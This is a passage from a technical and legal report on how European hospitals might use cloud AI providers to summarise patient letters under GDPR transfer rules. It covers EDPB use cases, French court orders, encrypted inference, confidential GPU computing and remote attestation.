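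In use case 5, the exporter splits the data so that no single part reveals anything, and sends the parts to independent processors in different jurisdictions. The processors may compute on the parts jointly, using secure multi-party computation, as long as none of them learns anything new. The method must be secure even against participants who break the protocol (active adversaries). There must be no evidence that authorities in those countries cooperate in a way that would let them reassemble the data, and no single authority may have the power to reach all the parts.

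### When the processor has to read the data

In use case 6, which describes most cloud computing, a processor in a third country needs unencrypted data to do its job, and the authorities there have powers that go beyond what is necessary and proportionate. The EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for this case, considering the current state of the art. Encryption in transit and in storage, even together, is not enough if the importer has the keys.

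The EDPB left open the possibility that later technology could serve the same business purpose "without requiring access in the clear". A technology that lets the processor do the work without reading the data would meet this test, but one that only protects the data better while the processor reads it would not obviously do so.

In use case 7, a company in a third country, often in the same corporate group, reads the data for shared business purposes, such as running personnel services or phoning customers. The EDPB again could not envision an effective measure, but this time it did not mention the state of the art or future technology. It did not explain why. A likely reason is that people in use case 7 have to read the data to do their jobs, which no advance in computing would change, whereas the reader in use case 6 is usually a machine.

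The hospital's position is better than use case 6 might suggest, because the 2023 adequacy decision currently covers participating American companies. But the EDPB noted that the GDPR's general security rules may require exporters to take the same technical measures even when an adequacy decision exists or the data is processed inside the EEA.

### The objection that this rules out the cloud

The EDPB published a draft in November 2020 and received many complaints. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Comments on EDPB Recommendations 01/2020 (Supplementary Measures)* (2020) made the main one, that the draft's conditions would make the standard clauses "virtually worthless" because companies mostly send data abroad so that somebody there can read it, and many online services cannot work on encrypted data. The Confederation expected companies to rely instead on the GDPR's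 exceptions for particular situations, which would leave people with less protection than before. It also gave the example of a hospital with a critical fault at night that only a maintenance team in the United States can repair, and only by opening the data.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2020), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, objected most to use cases 3, 6 and 7. It wanted the EDPB to permit plain-text access in some circumstances, leave key management to the companies, and count hosting in the EU as a supplementary measure. By contrast, noyb supported the draft's general direction.

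The industry's complaint accurately described use case 6, but the EDPB kept the use case and its conclusion. It mostly changed the assessment that leads to that conclusion, as a marked-up copy of the EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) shows. In the draft, exporters were not to rely on how likely the authorities were to access their data. In the final version, an exporter that might fall under a problematic law can proceed without supplementary measures if it has no reason to believe that the law will apply in practice to its data or its importer. It must demonstrate this in a detailed report, which its legal representative should endorse. An importer's statement that it has never received a request can support the case but never decide it alone.

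Other changes were smaller. The draft required "flawless" encryption, while the final version requires correct and well-maintained encryption. The draft allowed trusted key holders outside the EEA only in countries with an adequacy decision, while the final version accepts any jurisdiction whose protection is essentially equivalent. In the heading over use cases 6 and 7, the draft stated that no effective measures could be found, while the final version states that none were identified.

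The EDPB's legal concession to ordinary cloud use lets a company escape use case 6 by proving that a surveillance law does not reach its data in practice. If it cannot prove this, encryption with provider-held keys will not help. The exceptions, which the Czech industry predicted companies would fall back on, are also narrow, because the Irish regulator later held in Meta's case that they cannot justify systematic bulk transfers.

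### Two French orders, with and without an outside key

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on two health services hosted in Europe by American cloud providers. Campaigners and medical unions brought both cases under an urgent procedure in which the judge can intervene only against a serious and manifestly illegal infringement of a fundamental freedom. The applicants argued that US authorities could order the provider's group to hand over health data, even though neither service was sending that data to the United States by agreement. In both cases the judge applied the *Schrems II* criteria, which concern transfers, to a controller's relationship with its processor.

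The first case concerned the Health Data Hub, a public platform that gathers French health records for research and used them during the pandemic. It had contracted with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, and the data was stored in the Netherlands. In the Conseil d'État's order of 13 October 2020, *Association le Conseil national du logiciel libre et autres*, the judge found that precautions around the encryption and the storage of the keys reduced the risk, but that the technical measures did not remove every possibility of Microsoft accessing the data. The judge therefore could not rule out that Microsoft would comply with a request under section 702, in breach of the GDPR.

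The judge nevertheless refused to suspend the platform, for several reasons. The Court of Justice had not ruled on American companies that process data within the EU. The applicants alleged only a risk of a breach. The national health insurer pseudonymised the records before they reached the platform, which then encrypted them with Microsoft's tools. Pandemic research was of strong public interest, and the judge saw no equivalent technical means of doing it at the time. The judge did order the platform to amend its contract within fifteen days to specify that the "law" under which Microsoft might disclose data meant only EU or member state law. This is an odd remedy for a risk that the judge had found to be technical, because neither version of the contract binds an American agency. The authorities had said that they meant to eliminate the risk, for instance by choosing another processor.

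Doctolib was one of three companies that managed Covid vaccination appointments for the French health ministry. It hosted its data with AWS Sarl, Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, in data centres in France and Germany. Unlike the Health Data Hub, it used encryption that relied on a trusted third party in France, to prevent outsiders from reading the data. In *Association InterHop et autres*, an order of 12 March 2021, the Conseil d'État judge counted this in Doctolib's favour and rejected the application.

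The key was only one of the judge's reasons for not suspending the partnership. The data identified people and their appointments but did not give medical grounds for vaccination, since people only declared on their honour that they qualified. Doctolib deleted the data within three months of the appointment, and users could delete their accounts themselves. Doctolib and Amazon had also agreed a procedure for contesting any official request that was general or contrary to European rules. The Conseil d'État's press release, *The urgent applications judge does not suspend the partnership* (2021), lists the nature of the data first and the key last.

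The judge found that the level of protection was not "manifestly insufficient", given the safeguards and the data concerned, but did not find that the arrangement complied with the GDPR. The hearing was on 8 March, ten days after the application was lodged, and a full trial could have reached a different result. The judge also did not discuss where the decryption took place. If the appointments were readable on Amazon's servers while the booking service processed them, Doctolib's arrangement would be closer to use case 6 than to encrypted storage.

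The applicants lost both cases, and the data in the second were much less sensitive, so comparing the two orders does not establish that the outside key made the difference. The orders do show that a French judge will give weight to who holds the keys, and will notice when the provider's own tools do the encrypting. A hospital can take little reassurance from them if its patient letters consist largely of the medical reasons that Doctolib did not collect.

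### Why inference breaks the mechanism

The hospital can apply use case 1 to its archive of letters today by encrypting them on its own computers, keeping the key, and storing the encrypted letters wherever it likes. This is not enough if it wants a provider's AI system to summarize the letters, because the system generally needs the unencrypted text.

The model needs the letter unencrypted. Whether the hospital releases the data key, an outside key holder unwraps that key on request, or the hospital sends the text directly, the provider's server can read the letter for as long as inference takes. In each case, the hospital moves from use case 1 to use case 6.

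Keys held outside the provider still protect stored letters, finished summaries and any logs before and after inference. If the provider also keeps a strict promise to erase text immediately after processing, an order can reach only the text in the machine at that moment. But the authority may be able to order the provider to copy letters as they arrive, and the hospital's key would not prevent that.

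Pseudonymisation, unlike encryption, can stay in place while a model processes the data. A model can summarise a letter about "Patient A", and the hospital can put the name back afterwards. This may satisfy the EDPB for a short, standard report, but probably not for a long medical history, because the details that identify the patient are often needed in the summary.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

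Two families of cryptography would let a provider run the model without reading the letter, as the EDPB's sentence on future technology describes.

One method is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. In Fan, Chen and colleagues' *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (2026), the client turns the text into lists of numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server, along with evaluation keys that let the server compute on the data but not decrypt it. The server keeps the model's weights unencrypted, runs all 32 layers on the encrypted data, and returns a result that only the client can decrypt.

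This is slow partly because each multiplication uses up some of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the server has to refresh the encrypted data in an expensive step called bootstrapping. The scheme also offers little beyond addition and multiplication, whereas a language model needs exponentials, divisions and square roots as well. Engineers replace these with polynomials that come close enough. An example is softmax, the function that turns a list of scores x into positive weights that add up to one, and so decides how much attention the model pays to each earlier word. Its exponentials grow too fast for a polynomial to follow. Fan and colleagues therefore divide the scores by 2 several times, compute softmax where the numbers are small, and climb back up with the identity

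softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

The identity holds because squaring the exponential of a score doubles the score in the exponent, and the division makes the weights add up to one again. Each step up requires more multiplications and another approximation. The polynomials are accurate only within the range of values the engineers measured on sample texts, so Fan and colleagues add safety margins and checks. A hospital would be running a close approximation of the model it had tested, and would need to test that approximation too.

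Secure multi-party computation instead splits each number among several computers. Suppose two servers count only up to 99 and then start again at 0. The hospital splits the secret number 7 into 58 and 49, which add up to 107 and so wrap around to 7, and gives one part to each server. Each part alone looks random. To multiply the secret by a known weight of 3, each server triples its own part, which gives 74 and 47. The hospital adds these to get 121, which wraps around to 21, and neither server learns the secret or the result.

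Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because the result includes the product of one server's part of the first number and the other server's part of the second. To compute that product, the servers need random numbers prepared in advance and must exchange messages. Functions such as softmax take many rounds of this. In ordinary inference, most of the work is multiplying by the weights, but under either kind of cryptography, most of it is computing these functions.

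### What it costs

The best overview is *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, October 2026), which reviews 62 systems. It uses published times for four leading systems to project how long each would take to produce one token of an answer with models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Without encryption, a 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token.

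| System and method | Published, 7–13 billion | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties, with key material prepared by a third | 23–38 seconds | about 2 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| PUMA: three servers sharing the data | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes | about 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours | about 13 hours |
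| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption only, one request | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours | about 23 hours |

Das and colleagues put the overhead at three to five orders of magnitude. The reported times do not rank the systems fairly, because their inventors measured them under different conditions. The reviewers could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems. SIGMA's figures leave out the preparation, which requires 255 to 419 gigabytes of key material per query for the smaller models and about 1.4 terabytes at 70 billion parameters. Sending 1.4 terabytes over a fast local network would take about twenty minutes. NEXUS reduces its time to 52 seconds per token when it handles 32 requests together.

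Newer work on homomorphic encryption has improved on NEXUS, at least for smaller models. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) reported in February generating a token with Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in under 100 seconds on a GPU. In September, Fan and colleagues ran the same model over a 128-token input, roughly a hundred words, in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware.

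At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token summary would take more than eight hours. A task that needs only one pass through the model, such as sorting short notes by department, would be tolerable if run overnight, though an ordinary letter is longer than 128 tokens.

Most of these systems also need the client's help for every token. The hospital's computer decrypts the result, picks the next token, encrypts it and sends it back. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that keeps the whole process encrypted on the server, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready. The system ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 0.1 billion parameters. On an H100, it took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token.

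The speed of cryptographically protected inference has improved much faster than the size of the models it can handle. The largest model run with full protection of this kind has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, according to Das and colleagues, while providers' models have passed a trillion. A 70-billion-parameter system exists, but it encrypts only part of the computation. Trusted execution environments, by contrast, slow inference by less than 7%, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). Cryptography alone cannot currently give a hospital a capable model that summarises its letters during working hours.

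### Whether the cryptography would satisfy the EDPB

If the computation required were not an obstacle, homomorphic encryption would fit the EDPB's sentence well, because the provider could process the data without having anything readable to surrender. It would not let the hospital keep all of its promises, though. Fan and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the data. A server that broke the protocol could run a less compute-intensive model on the encrypted letter, and the encryption would not let the hospital detect the change. The length of the text is also public in their design, so an authority could still learn that the hospital had sent a long letter at a certain time.

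Multi-party computation has more difficulty meeting the legal conditions. Most of the 62 systems assume that every participant follows the protocol, whereas use case 5 requires security against participants who cheat. This matters because a state that can order a company to hand over its part of the data might also order it to deviate from the protocol. Protection against cheating exists, but it adds substantially to an already prohibitive overhead. The servers must also not all be within reach of one authority. Three servers in Frankfurt, Dublin and Singapore would not meet that condition if American companies ran all of them, because of the CLOUD Act.

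## How confidential computing shields data while it is processed

In confidential computing, the model processes unencrypted data inside hardware that prevents the operator from reading it. The protection is weaker than that of homomorphic encryption, but the method is fast enough for large models. Data protection authorities have had to decide how much the weaker protection matters.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of confidential computing requires a "hardware-based, attested" trusted execution environment (TEE). In a short guide for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, Attoresi explains that a TEE should prevent outsiders from reading or changing the data, or altering the code that processes it. Preventing changes to the code also protects secrecy, because an operator that could change the program could make it reveal the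 data.

### Keeping the hypervisor out

Cloud operators rarely give a customer a whole computer. A program called the hypervisor divides each physical machine into virtual machines (VMs), which behave like separate computers with their own operating systems. The hypervisor assigns memory to each VM, so it can normally read all the VMs' memory, and so can an administrator who controls the hypervisor.

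In a confidential VM, the processor prevents the hypervisor from reading the VM's data. It creates an encryption key for each VM and keeps it inaccessible to the hypervisor. A circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so anyone who copies the memory gets ciphertext.

Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from tampering with memory. It could restore an old encrypted page or swap two pages, making the software misbehave without reading any of the data. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two main technologies for confidential VMs, therefore also guard against such tampering.

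Large language models also need GPUs, and an ordinary GPU cannot read a confidential VM's private memory. NVIDIA solved this with a confidential mode that works only with a confidential VM. The mode first appeared in the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and then in the newer Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300).

### The path of one patient letter

Suppose the hospital's provider runs the model in a confidential VM with one H100. The hospital has checked the VM's attestation report, a signed statement of which software the hardware loaded. A letter then goes through the following steps.

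1. The hospital's computer encrypts the letter with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, and sends it to the data centre. The network card cannot write to the VM's private memory, so it leaves the encrypted letter in a shared area, where the VM's software collects it. The hypervisor or an administrator can copy the letter here, but gets only ciphertext, the sender's address and the length of the message.
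2. The software in the VM decrypts the letter and splits it into tokens. That software can now read it. The hypervisor, and an administrator who copies the machine's memory, still get ciphertext.
3. The NVIDIA driver, the program in the VM that controls the GPU, encrypts the tokens with keys it agreed with the GPU when the VM started. It puts them in another shared area, the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. The hypervisor can read the buffer, and a technician could clip a probe to the connection, but both would find only ciphertext.
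4. The GPU computes on the readable numbers. A firewall on the chip blocks the rest of the machine from the protected region, and the GPU's computing units cannot write outside it. An administrator can see little more than general data about the card's health.
5. The GPU encrypts each new token and returns it through the bounce buffer. The VM's software decrypts the token, converts it to text and encrypts the summary for the hospital. If the service sends every token as soon as it is ready, an administrator watching the traffic can roughly count them.
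6. Whatever the software saves goes to the operator's storage, which holds ciphertext only if the software encrypted the file first. TDX does not do this automatically. Its users must set up disk encryption themselves, as Chrapek and colleagues point out.

When the VM shuts down, the hardware destroys the keys, and the GPU wipes its memory before the next customer gets it.

This protection depends on the hospital's encrypted connection ending inside the VM. Cloud services often decrypt traffic earlier, at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. An administrator there could read every letter before it reached the TEE.

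NVIDIA has published few details of its confidential mode, and much of the software is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the mode works on an H100 by monitoring the parts of the driver whose code is public. The researchers also wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and tried to read about four million locations in the GPU's control registers. The share of reads that returned a value was 7.94% without the confidential mode and 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those 1,042 locations are for.

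They could not inspect the closed software that carries users' data and model weights to the GPU, so they marked its security as unknown, though they reasoned that it must encrypt what it carries. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. When they copied 8.25 gigabytes from a B200 to its VM, the VM's encryption library decrypted 8.44 gigabytes. So bulk data does cross the link encrypted, but measuring volume cannot rule out a flaw in how the software encrypts it.

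Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. The H100 leaves data in its memory unencrypted and relies on a firewall to protect it. To get around the firewall, an attacker would have to open the chip's package and probe inside, which NVIDIA does not promise to prevent. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell encrypts this memory, and Asad and Grunseid describe it the same way. But Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the B300, a Blackwell GPU, only firewalls it. They cite work on the H100 for this, which does not settle the question for the newer chip.

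### Models that need several GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has its weights spread over several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. According to Nvidia's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), its Hopper and Blackwell generations protect this traffic differently. With Hopper, one VM takes all eight GPUs in the machine, and the links between them are unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links and lets one VM use up to eight GPUs.

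That is enough for models with far more than the 13 billion parameters at which fully cryptographic methods have stalled. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion parameters, on four and on eight B200 GPUs. Spreading a model over several machines is harder, because the confidential mode blocks the direct path that GPUs in different machines normally use to exchange data. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that its next generation will protect a whole rack of GPUs at nearly full speed.

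### What it costs in speed

The overhead of less than 7% mentioned earlier is accurate for some set-ups but much too low for others. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses in that range in 2025, with a small model on one H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found losses about twice as high or higher on the same type of chip, and users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. NVIDIA, the chip's manufacturer, advertises 98% of normal performance in its own test, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, but the losses it lists for individual workloads run up to 7.5%.

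| Measured by | Model | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | one H100, Microsoft's cloud | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion; Qwen3, 30 billion | one H100, Google's cloud | 15%; 17% |
| Yin and Wang | several models | B300 | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | one B200 | 34–39% |
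| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | four; eight B200s | 1.5%; 3% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 server with eight GPUs | 1–7.5% |

Throughput here means tokens per second. Wang and colleagues themselves print 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed.

The spread comes mostly from communication between the VM and the GPU, not from the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that the B300 performs the matrix multiplications that dominate inference equally fast with and without protection, to within 0.2%. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends work to the GPU. vLLM, a common serving program, did this about 185 times for each round of new tokens, which added over 2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the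 instructions removes nearly all of this delay.

Standard software also saves time by fetching the last token while the GPU is already working on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU sits idle until the fetch finishes. This idle time explains the 34–39% loss, and a patch that moves the fetching to a separate thread brought the loss on one GPU below 1%. Yin and Wang reached much the same diagnosis and recovered 57% of the lost speed by changing one setting. They ran most benchmarks only once, so their large effects are more reliable than their exact percentages.

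No software patch removes the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is greatest while the model processes the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts on eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.4% loss of throughput for 256-token answers but only 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The headline figures of 1.5% and 3% are for the long answers. A hospital that summarises letters sends long texts and needs short answers, so its provider should expect a loss of about 14%, which means buying about a sixth more machines for the same work.

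Zhu and colleagues measured language models running under confidential computing on Hopper GPUs in 2024 and found that transfers between processor and GPU were an important source of delay. They still are, and GPUs have since become faster while the protected link has not kept up. It carries 10 to 12 gigabytes per second on both the H200 and the B300, compared with about 55 without protection. Yin and Wang saw performance losses of about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on a B300, though the B300 ran a newer version of the software. Newer hardware can encrypt the link directly and avoid the bounce buffer, but the processor, GPU and drivers must all support this, and Asad and Grunseid could not yet use it on their machines.

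A hospital with modest needs could also do without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a single Intel processor, where protection reduced throughput by less than 10%, and found this cheaper than a confidential GPU for small workloads. A 70-billion-parameter model needed two processors and, unlike the smaller model, generated text more slowly than a person reads.

### What stays outside the protection

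The hardware does not keep the service running. The operator can cut the power or the network connection at any time, and both NVIDIA and the Hopper researchers say the mode is not meant to prevent this. If an embargo or a court order forced the operator to drop the hospital as a customer, patient letters would stay secret, but the hospital would no longer get summaries.

As with homomorphic encryption, the operator still learns when the hospital sends letters and roughly how long they are. This reveals little about a single hospital, but a specialist clinic's address may reveal something about its patients. Gu and colleagues found more detailed leaks between the VM and the GPU. The commands are encrypted in transit, but the queues that hold them have readable labels, and the time a transfer takes roughly indicates its size. A hostile host could also change the pointers in those queues and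 so repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. None of it exposes the text of a prompt, though it could help an attacker infer what kind of work the GPU is doing.

Faults in the software inside the VM are more dangerous, because that software can read everything. A confidential VM contains a complete operating system as well as the program that serves the model. An intruder who breaks in over the internet through a bug in any of this software can read the same data as that program, even while the processor and GPU continue to encrypt correctly. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP themselves, which Intel and AMD have to fix with updates, and people with physical access to the machine have further ways to attack it.

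Software in a TEE can also be written to send data out. It can copy each letter to a log on an ordinary disk or send it to an outside search service, because the hardware stops others from reaching into the VM but does not restrict what the VM sends out. This limits the protection a TEE offers against the provider. If the provider wrote the software, it decides what data leaves the VM, and whether it keeps its promises about retention and purpose depends on that code.

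The same holds for compelled access. An authority that orders the operator to copy the machine's memory gets ciphertext, but one that orders the provider to ship a new version of the software with a hidden copy function could get every later letter. The hospital is protected from this only if it can detect the change and if somebody has examined the version it accepted. Attestation addresses the first condition.

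### Products of different strength

Sellers use the word "confidential" for products and services that offer very different degrees of protection. *Confidential computing* (2025), from the Swiss government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), finds the market hard to navigate because terminology is inconsistent.

Some products, such as AMD's original SEV, do little more than encrypt a VM's memory. The later SEV-SNP also defends against tampering by the hypervisor. Nertney and Mandakolathur name SEV as the minimum for NVIDIA's confidential mode on AMD processors and recommend SEV-SNP but do not require it, so a buyer has to ask which one is running.

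Products also differ in how much software the customer has to trust. Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect only one application or part of one, which gives an attacker fewer bugs to look for than a confidential VM with a whole operating system. But SGX is harder to use, and Chrapek and colleagues measured overheads of up to 230% for models that needed two processors.

NVIDIA also offers a weaker confidential GPU mode for developers, which keeps the encryption on but reopens access to the performance counters. These counters could help an attacker infer what the chip is doing, so a machine in this mode is suitable for testing but not for patient letters.

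Protection also depends on who makes the hardware. The NCSC considers it extremely difficult in practice for an operator and a separate chip maker to collude and keep it secret. Amazon both operates Nitro Enclaves, which isolate sensitive parts of a customer's software, and designed the system they rely on, so no second company would have to collude. Nitro Enclaves may still stop a rogue administrator, but they offer less protection against Amazon as a company or against a state that can give Amazon orders.

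Finally, a provider may use "confidential" in its everyday sense, for a service where few employees have access and all have signed a secrecy agreement. Such a service lacks the hardware and attestation that the Consortium's definition requires. An administrator with the right password could read the hospital's letters, so the hospital would be relying on a contract to prevent this.

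## Remote attestation: what is proved, to whom, and who checks

If a program inside the confidential VM copied patient letters, the hospital could not tell from the summaries, which would be just as good. Remote attestation lets the hospital hold back its letters, or the key to them, until someone has checked the hardware's signed report on what the VM has loaded.

### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for this procedure as RFC 9334. The document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to proceed. In the hospital's case, the attester is the confidential VM together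 with the processor it runs on, and the relying party is the hospital. The verifier could be the hospital, the operator, Intel or somebody else.

Attestation also relies on an endorser, usually the chip maker, to vouch that the hardware produces trustworthy evidence, and on a reference value provider to supply the measurements that count as good. One company can hold several roles. If the operator supplies the software, the list of good values and the verdict, the hospital has little more than the operator's word.

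The report can reach the verifier by two routes. In the RFC's background-check model, the hospital receives the report and forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer asks a university about an applicant's degree. In the passport model, the VM sends the report to the verifier, gets back a signed verdict, and shows that verdict to every customer. This saves work when one VM serves many hospitals, but the hospitals never see the report itself.

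When a service uses a GPU, the GPU is a second attester and signs its own report. The hospital's verifier has to check both the VM's report and the GPU's, because a genuine VM could otherwise pass letters to an unprotected GPU.

### From a random number to a key

With Intel's TDX, the exchange goes roughly as follows.

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number, a nonce, and sends it to the VM.
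2. Software in the VM generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and asks the processor for a report that includes this hash.
3. The processor writes the report, which contains the VM's measurements, its security settings and the firmware version as well as the hash.
4. A small Intel program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report comes from this machine and signs it. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
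5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, looks for its own nonce, and compares the measurements with the accepted values.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts a data key with the VM's public key and sends it. Only the VM can decrypt it.

The signature in step 4 can be trusted because a chain of certificates links it to Intel. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), the quoting enclave generates its own signing key. A second Intel program certifies that key with another key, derived from secrets in the processor, and Intel issues a certificate for this second key. Operators must also register each machine with Intel before attestation can work, according to Intel's guide *Infrastructure Setup*. Intel is therefore the root of trust, and anyone who steals a key from this chain can sign false reports.

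The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report from a machine it has since changed, but it does not establish when the measurements were taken. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have recorded its values at start-up, long before it signed them, and that its state may change immediately after signing.

Step 6 lets a European company that holds the hospital's master key refuse to unwrap a data key for any machine that is not running accepted software, even if the provider asks under a court order. An outside key holder could not do this without attestation. A model company can protect its weights on rented machines in the same way, by releasing the model, or the key to it, only after a successful check. The RFC lists this as one of its use cases.

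The hospital must also be sure that the VM in the report is the one at the other end of its connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who has stolen the service's web credentials could redirect the hospital to another machine, read each letter there, pass it on to the genuine VM and return the genuine summary. The hospital would still see a valid certificate, a valid report and correct answers.

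Including a public key in the report, as in step 2, closes this gap as long as the private key never leaves the VM. But some services use one long-lived key pair for every connection, so an attacker who steals the private key once can keep using reports that contain the public key. The researchers' system, TLSLatch, attests a key that the server creates for a single connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds.

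### What a TDX report contains

Intel documents the layout of a TDX quote byte by byte. The body is 584 bytes long, and the hospital needs these fields most.

| Field | Size in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 | Security versions of the components that TDX depends on |
| MRSEAM | 48 | Measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 | Settings of the VM, including whether debugging is on |
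| MRTD | 48 | Measurement of the VM's initial contents |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 each | Four registers for measurements after the launch |
| REPORTDATA | 64 | Anything the software in the VM wants to include, such as the hash from step 2 |

MRTD covers the VM's initial configuration and its firmware, the small program that starts the operating system. It could be identical for a service that summarises letters and for a web shop. What distinguishes them appears in the four RTMR registers, which software in the VM can extend but never set directly:

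new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here ‖ joins the two values end to end, and SHA-384 is the hash function. Each stage measures the next one before starting it, so the firmware measures the operating system and the operating system measures the programs. A rogue program that starts last cannot erase the entry an earlier stage made for it. But if the operating system later downloads a program and runs it without measuring it, the registers do not change.

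The hospital also has to know which component belongs in which register. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential VMs in the public clouds, puts the boot settings in the third register. Rezabek and colleagues put them in the second and use the third for applications. A customer cannot interpret the values unless the provider publishes which scheme its software follows.

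*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation for confidential VMs, the lowest of which covers only the processor and its security engine. A customer who checks only that level confirms that the chip is genuine but learns nothing about the code that processes their data.

If the debug bit in TDATTRIBUTES is set, the host operator can read the VM's private memory. The signature is still valid and the measurements can still match, so a verifier that checks only those would approve the VM anyway.

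### From a hash to a meaning

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it behaves well. If the approved version copies all the data it handles to an outside disk, its measurement will still match. To check how the program behaves, people have to read the source code and confirm that it produced the measured version.

The classic way to link published code to the attested program is to compile the code again and compare the hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same program, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often include the time of compilation, the names of folders on the developer's computer, or whichever version of a library was current that day, and a single different byte changes the hash completely.

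Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE deployments and could reproduce the reference value for only ten. For 88, the developers had left the source code, the reference value or both unpublished. Of the remaining 27, seven matched with the public instructions alone and three more after the developers helped. For one of those three, a Microsoft framework, the missing information was the name of the folder in which Microsoft had built the program.

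None of the three TDX deployments was reproducible. Only one, Secret Network, provided both code and reference values. Its MRTD and one of the four registers matched, but the other three did not, and the developers gave the researchers no explanation.

These figures are limited evidence about AI services because the sample is mostly SGX software, and about a quarter of it is academic prototypes, none of which were reproducible. Among the other 84 projects, 12% were reproducible. Four of the 15 projects on AMD's SEV-SNP were reproducible, which is evidence against one interviewed developer's opinion that whole confidential VMs are too large to reproduce.

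The obstacle to reproducible builds seems to be priorities more than technology. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used tools designed for reproducible builds were reproducible, compared with 5% of those with no identifiable build system. Of the 12 SGX developers interviewed, only one called reproducibility a priority. Another said that one employee had needed five or six weeks to achieve it, which is not much for a commercial product. The developer who treated it as a priority found that customers lose interest once they learn what verification involves, and are content with a "checkbox".

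Attested builds are an alternative for software that developers cannot build reproducibly. In *Kettle* (2026), the customer names a version of the source code and supplies a nonce. A fresh confidential VM compiles that version and returns the program with a hardware-signed record of the build's inputs and outputs. The customer does not have to repeat the build, but has to trust the hardware and the build software. The build software is reproducible, so one careful check of it can serve many programs.

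*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends the idea to source code that a company wants to keep secret. The builder publishes only hashes of the source code, the build settings and the finished program, and the hardware signs them together. An AI provider could use this without publishing its server software. However, the source code hash is useful to the hospital only if someone it trusts, such as an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, has read the code with that hash.

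### Public logs and updates

Even careful reviewers can only examine the versions they know about. A provider could publish a clean program for anyone to inspect but run a different one for a single customer, and an authority might order it to do so.

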